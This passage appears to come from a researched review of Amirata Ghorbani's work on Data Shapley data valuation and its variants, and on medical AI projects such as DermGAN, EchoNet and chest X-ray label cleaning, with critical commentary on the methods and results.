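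Real training problems have structure, however. Data Shapley selects the best data if performance always rises with the sum of fixed scores, one per example, or if every good example is at least as useful as every bad one, whatever other data is present. In experiments on clean datasets, the top-valued examples did about as well as an average random selection, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, they matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections. Two of Ghorbani and Zou's main tests, with flipped labels and web images, therefore used the kind of data that suits the method. Their patient data had no added errors, so the method also succeeded on a harder test.

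Tian and colleagues trace the failures to reducing each example's strengths to one number. Choosing the highest numbers can fill a training set with near-duplicates or with examples of a single class. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each test example $v$ and chooses the set $M$ that maximises

$$\sum_{v} -e^{-\lambda\,\hat{u}_v(M)}$$

where $\hat{u}_v(M)$ is the total value of the chosen data for $v$ and $\lambda$ controls how quickly extra value stops counting. Once the chosen data supports one test example well, the method favours data that helps with others. The separate values require no extra training, because an ordinary accuracy score already averages over the test examples. NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every size tested, including when Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

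### Values from a single training run

Repeated training puts the original estimators out of reach for large language models. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, value the data during ordinary training instead. A network learns through many small updates, each based on a batch of examples. For a small update, the effect on the loss for a test example $v$ is close to the sum of the separate effects of the examples in the batch. If a fall in loss counts as positive, the value of training example $z$ is approximately

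$$\sum_{t:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, v)\cdot\nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

where $w_t$ is the network's parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ the step size, $\mathcal{B}_t$ the batch and $\ell$ the loss. An example earns value when the update it calls for would also improve the answer on $v$.

This version treats the effects within each step as separate, so it ignores the interactions that were the main argument for using the Shapley value over leave-one-out. When effects simply add up, both rules give the same result. A more accurate version includes interactions within each batch, so near-duplicates share their value. The simple version takes barely longer than normal training, and the more accurate one takes about twice as long as normal training.

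Wang and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, a small language model, using about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a public text collection. About 16% of the texts had negative values under the more accurate version, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered the collection. When Wang and colleagues removed the texts with negative values and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Computing the values took a full training run, so the method saves computation overall only if a developer reuses the cleaned data.

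The method also measures something narrower than the original does. Each step starts from a network that has already learned from all the earlier data, so the values do not show how the model would have turned out without an example from the start. Developers also need the test data before training begins, so the method does not work when they choose it afterwards, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes. Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the values from saved copies of the network in such cases.

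### Data values as prices

Zou later suggested Data Shapley as a basis for payments, but in the 2019 paper he and Ghorbani write that they do not propose paying people exactly what their data is worth by this measure. Their results show one reason for caution, since such payments would depend heavily on the buyer's choice of model. They ranked the 22 Biobank centres using three learning algorithms for each of ten cancers, and the average correlation between two algorithms' rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

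Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, found that routine data preparation also affects data values. They removed some entries from nine datasets and filled the gaps with various standard methods. On one dataset, two ways of handling the gaps produced Data Shapley rankings with a correlation of only 0.32. A buyer could exploit this by choosing the method that lowers the price.

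They also found that data from people in under-represented groups often had lower values. For example, removing low-value records from a German credit dataset tended to reduce the share of women. In Ghorbani and Zou's hospital readmission data, racial minorities also had lower values, but in their face-classification test the most valuable 20% of training images were all of women. Only 21% of the training images showed women, while the test set was balanced by sex and skin colour. Data from a group that is rare in the training set can therefore have a high value if the test set represents that group well, and a low value if it doesn't.

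Naggita and LaChance argue against using data values as prices, and propose that anyone who publishes them should attach a standard document, a DValCard, describing the data preparation, valuation method, test data, intended use and ethical risks. Their sample card covers a dataset of 1,600 handwritten digits, with six measurements each. In it they report that Gradient Shapley took about 24 hours on a laptop, and they advise against using the values to select data.

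In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) question the symmetry condition, under which interchangeable data gets equal value. If one company copies another's data, Data Shapley splits the credit equally between the original and the copy. Their alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, puts contributions into ordered groups, with original data before anything derived from it. It averages only over orders that follow this sequence, so symmetry holds within each group but not between groups. In the earlier example, two hospitals add 20 points each alone and 25 together, so each receives 12.5 points under Data Shapley. If hospital B had derived its data from A's, the asymmetric version would give A 20 points and B 5.

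In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, choosing datasets by these values improved the fine-tuning of language models. But the order affects how much each supplier earns, so suppliers have a reason to dispute it. When the records support more than one order, the method can also measure how much each value depends on which order is right.

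## Medical AI, the dissertation and the record since 2021

Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley on patient records and skin photographs, but Ghorbani also worked on medical AI for its own sake. Papers from 2019 to 2022 cover skin conditions, heart ultrasound, chest X-rays and prostate cancer. Colleagues later continued the heart research with a clinical trial.

### Synthetic skin images

Medical datasets often contain few examples of rare diseases, so models trained on them recognise those diseases poorly. In *DermGAN* (2019), Ghorbani, Natarajan and colleagues tried to address this shortage by generating artificial photographs. Ghorbani was the first author and did the work as an intern at Google Health. The real photographs came from a service that lets dermatologists diagnose patients remotely, which supplied 49,920 images from 17 clinical sites but fewer than 200 examples of melanoma.

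DermGAN is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a coloured map into a photograph, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the result from a real one. The map's background encodes the patient's skin tone, and its rectangles mark the type, size and position of the condition. Training also penalises the generator for differences from the corresponding real photograph, with an extra penalty inside the rectangles. Without that extra penalty, a standard measure of distance from real images rose from 122.4 to 174.0. Users can edit the map to enlarge the condition or show it on darker skin.

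Ten people looked through 80 real and 80 synthetic images and picked out the ones they found realistic. On average they chose 52% of the real images and 30% of the synthetic ones. The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual conditions, which range from 37% to 50%.

In the more important test, Ghorbani and colleagues added 20,000 synthetic images of eight less common conditions to a classifier's training data. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50% across 27 categories. The F1 score for melanoma, which combines the share of melanomas found with the share of melanoma diagnoses that were correct, rose from 0.148 to 0.282, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The F1 score for ordinary moles fell by 0.113. The paper gives no result for repeating the real photographs of rare conditions instead, so some of the gain may have come from a better balance of categories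 and not from the synthetic images themselves.

### Heart ultrasound, from still images to video

Cardiologists use ultrasound to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat:

$$\text{ejection fraction} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{contracted}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

If the chamber holds 100 ml when full and 45 ml after contracting, the ejection fraction is 55%. Doctors use this figure to decide who should receive some life-prolonging treatments, but measuring it requires someone to trace the chamber's outline by hand, and two readers often disagree.

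Ghorbani, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms*, trained a network called EchoNet on scans from Stanford Hospital. Ghorbani was again the first author. The team took labels from doctors' existing reports and patient records, so they didn't have to label the images again. EchoNet made a separate prediction for each of 20 still frames from a video, then averaged the results.

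On 337 new patients, EchoNet's estimates of ejection fraction were off by 7.0 percentage points on average, compared with 9.9 for guessing the average patient's value. It was better at detecting pacemaker leads, with an AUC of 0.89. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the feature than to a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. EchoNet also estimated age and sex, which cardiologists can't normally read from a heart scan. Its age estimates were off by 9.8 years on average, compared with 13.4 for guessing the average age, and it identified sex with an AUC of 0.88.

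The team used saliency maps to check what EchoNet relied on. They cited the fragility paper as a reason to choose the type of map carefully, and chose SmoothGrad partly because its maps are less sensitive to perturbations. Kiourti and colleagues later found that SmoothGrad was stable but unfaithful, which weakens the case for that choice. The team also did a more direct check by covering the pacemaker lead in an image, which changed EchoNet's answer to "no pacemaker". This shows that the answer depended on the lead, which a map can only suggest, but the paper describes the check only for example images.

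All the scans came from one hospital and one type of ultrasound machine, and Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged that EchoNet did not outperform people at measuring the heart. They suggested making better use of the heart's motion, which a network that processes one frame at a time cannot track.

Ouyang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Video-based AI for beat-to-beat assessment of cardiac function*, did this with a new system, EchoNet-Dynamic. Ghorbani was the third author of the paper, which appeared in *Nature*. The system works in three steps:

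1. One network outlines the pumping chamber in every frame. It learned from human tracings of just two frames per video, one with the chamber full and one with it contracted.
2. The changing size of the outline shows where each heartbeat occurs, and the system cuts a 32-frame clip around it.
3. A second network, which analyses space and time together, estimates the ejection fraction for each clip. The system then averages the estimates over all the beats.

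The team used 10,030 videos, each from a different Stanford patient, to develop and test the system. The average error was 4.1 percentage points on new Stanford patients and 6.0 on 2,895 videos from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles. The system was not trained further on the Cedars-Sinai data, so the second figure better indicates how it would perform elsewhere. Part of the increase may come from differences in how doctors at the two hospitals read the videos, because their readings served as the correct answers.

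For ejection fraction, the abstract's claim that the system is better than human experts rests mainly on evidence of consistency. Two sonographers each scanned the same 55 patients on the same day. The system's two estimates for a patient typically differed by 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the standard human method. Because a consistent method can still be inaccurate, Ouyang and colleagues also asked experts to review the 40 videos on which the system and the original reading disagreed most. Without knowing which estimate was which, the experts preferred the system's in 17 cases and judged the original reader's at least as good in the other 23.

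According to the paper's statement of contributions, Ghorbani, Ouyang, He and Zou developed and trained the algorithms, did the statistical analysis and made the figures. The team also released the full set of videos, with identifying details removed, for other researchers.

### From research to the clinic

He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, tested a later version of the system at Cedars-Sinai. They randomly assigned 3,495 scans to a first reading by the AI or by a sonographer, and a cardiologist then corrected the reading without being told its source. Cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than five points in 16.8% of the AI's readings and 27.2% of the sonographers'.

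Seeing a first reading can influence a cardiologist's judgement, so fewer corrections do not necessarily mean a more accurate result. A fairer comparison is between the final reading and the one another cardiologist made when the patient was originally treated. These differed by 6.3 points on average in the AI group and 7.2 in the sonographer group, a smaller but still clear advantage for the AI. The trial used old scans from one centre and did not test whether patients' health improved.

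Ghorbani is not among the trial's authors. Stanford University has a US patent on the heart algorithm and lists Ouyang, He, Zou and Euan Ashley, but not Ghorbani, as its innovators.

InVision Medical Technology has since brought related heart software to market. The FDA, the US regulator, cleared it in April 2024 (*InVision Precision LVEF (LVEF)*, 2024), and the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record lists Ouyang as the company's contact. Ouyang's involvement connects the company with the Stanford research but does not establish that the product uses EchoNet-Dynamic.

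### Finding wrong labels in chest X-rays

Ghorbani was second author of *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (Tang et al., 2020), which applied data valuation to ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The collection's creators used software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, which is much cheaper than having doctors label each image but introduces errors.

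The team calculated Data Shapley values for 2,000 of the X-rays according to how much each helped a simple model detect pneumonia. About 41.5% had negative values. Removing the least valuable images improved the model's accuracy on 610 other X-rays, while removing images at random made little difference. Three radiologists then relabelled 300 of the training images, and the team took the majority opinion as correct:

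| | 100 least valuable | 100 most valuable | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally labelled pneumonia | 13 | 100 | 5 |
| Wrong label | 65 | 22 | 20 |
| Wrongly labelled pneumonia | 13 | 22 | 4 |
| Wrongly labelled no pneumonia | 52 | 0 | 16 |

A low value was therefore a good sign that an image was mislabeled, but the most valuable images had about as many wrong labels as the random ones. All 22 mislabeled images in the high-value group showed an abnormality other than pneumonia, such as a mass in the lung. Tang and colleagues suggest that these images still helped because the model had so few real cases of pneumonia to learn from.

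The design of the test probably strengthened this effect. Only 10% of the training images had a pneumonia label, compared with about half of the 500 images used to score the model. Adding a training image labelled pneumonia was therefore likely to raise the score, even if the patient had a different lung problem.

The 500 images used for scoring also had software-generated labels, some of which were wrong, so the values were based partly on incorrect labels. This makes the result for low-value images more impressive because, unlike in the 2019 skin-lesion test, the method found many errors without any expert labels. Radiologists were needed only to check the results.

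The X-ray paper later appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports*. *Data Shapley Value for Handling Noisy Labels* (2021) cites that version and applies the same approach to CT scans of patients with suspected COVID-19 pneumonia.

### Prostate cancer

Ghorbani was the eleventh of 45 authors on a 2022 paper led by Andre Esteva in *npj Digital Medicine*. The paper's title describes using several kinds of patient data from large randomised trials to personalise prostate cancer therapy. dblp lists a 2023 author correction to the paper.

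Ghorbani was first author of two 2022 conference papers with Esteva and Zou. One is about grading the severity of prostate cancer from images of tissue slides. The other uses Data Shapley in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples an expert should label.

### The dissertation

According to Stanford Electrical Engineering's *James Zou and Amirata Ghorbani (PhD candidate) extend and adapt the Shapley* (2021), Ghorbani was still a doctoral candidate in February 2021. Ghorbani completed the dissertation later that year. John Pauly and Tsachy Weissman served on the committee with Zou.

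The dissertation's three parts cover interpretability and fairness, data valuation, and machine learning for healthcare. In the abstract, Ghorbani describes their shared purpose as "making the use of machine learning more responsible for the benefit of human beings". Ghorbani explains there that people need to understand a model's decisions before they can trust it or repair it, for example when it performs badly for one gender or race. They cannot fully understand those decisions without examining the training data, so Ghorbani treats data valuation as a form of interpretability.

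The heart research partly follows this approach, since the team checked whether EchoNet was using the right structures. But given the fragility paper's findings, an explanation must also be reliable to support the kind of trust the abstract describes.

### Views on payment for data

Ghorbani writes in the abstract that "data is the labor that trains machine learning models", but does not claim there that people who supply data deserve wages. The abstract repeats a point from Ghorbani and Zou's 2019 paper, that others have proposed compensating people for their data and that nobody has settled what a fair valuation would be. Ghorbani's contribution is a way to measure the value of data, which a payment scheme would need but which does not by itself show that anyone is owed money.

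Ghorbani takes a similar position in the slides for *Equitable Valuation of Data*, comparing data to fuel and describing three groups with an interest in its value. Engineers want to know which data is good and what more to collect, vendors need a price, and the individuals who produce data may want credit or compensation, a point Ghorbani leaves as a question.

They are more confident about the distributional version of Data Shapley, which they call "intrinsic" because it does not depend on a particular dataset. That is too strong, because the value still changes with the population the data comes from and the model the buyer trains. A hospital could not use the method to find one price that suits every buyer.

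Press coverage of this research mostly presents Zou's opinions. Every quotation in the Stanford Electrical Engineering article is Zou's, including the prediction that giving more weight to valuable images would make face recognition work better for minorities.

The dissertation's abstract and the slides focus on immediate questions: whether doctors and other users can trust a model, whether it treats groups fairly, and how to credit the people behind its data. Neither states a position on catastrophic risks from AI, AI regulation, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

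### Internships and later posts

Ghorbani's known industry experience consists of internships at Google Brain, which led to the work on visual concepts, and at Google Health, which led to DermGAN. The *Nature* paper acknowledges support from the Stanford Robert Bosch Graduate Fellowship, which funded Ghorbani's studies.

Ghorbani's employment after the doctorate is unknown. Searches for a personal home page and for profiles on LinkedIn and OpenReview, a website for reviewing conference papers, have turned up no later job. The papers with Esteva do not establish where Ghorbani worked, because researchers often collaborate across organisations.

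Ghorbani continued to publish for about two years after the dissertation. A 2021 preprint with Ramin Ansari, one of the few papers from this period that Zou did not co-author, is about predicting the energy released or absorbed when organic molecules dissolve. *Beyond Importance Scores* (2022), with Ghorbani as first author, returns to interpretability and covers models that use tables of data instead of images.

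The latest new paper in dblp's list, updated in January 2026, is *DataPerf*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. It proposes benchmarks for data-centric AI, the practice of improving models by improving their data. Ghorbani is the 25th of 47 authors. A July 2022 preprint already listed Ghorbani, so the conference date does not show that Ghorbani was still doing research in 2023.
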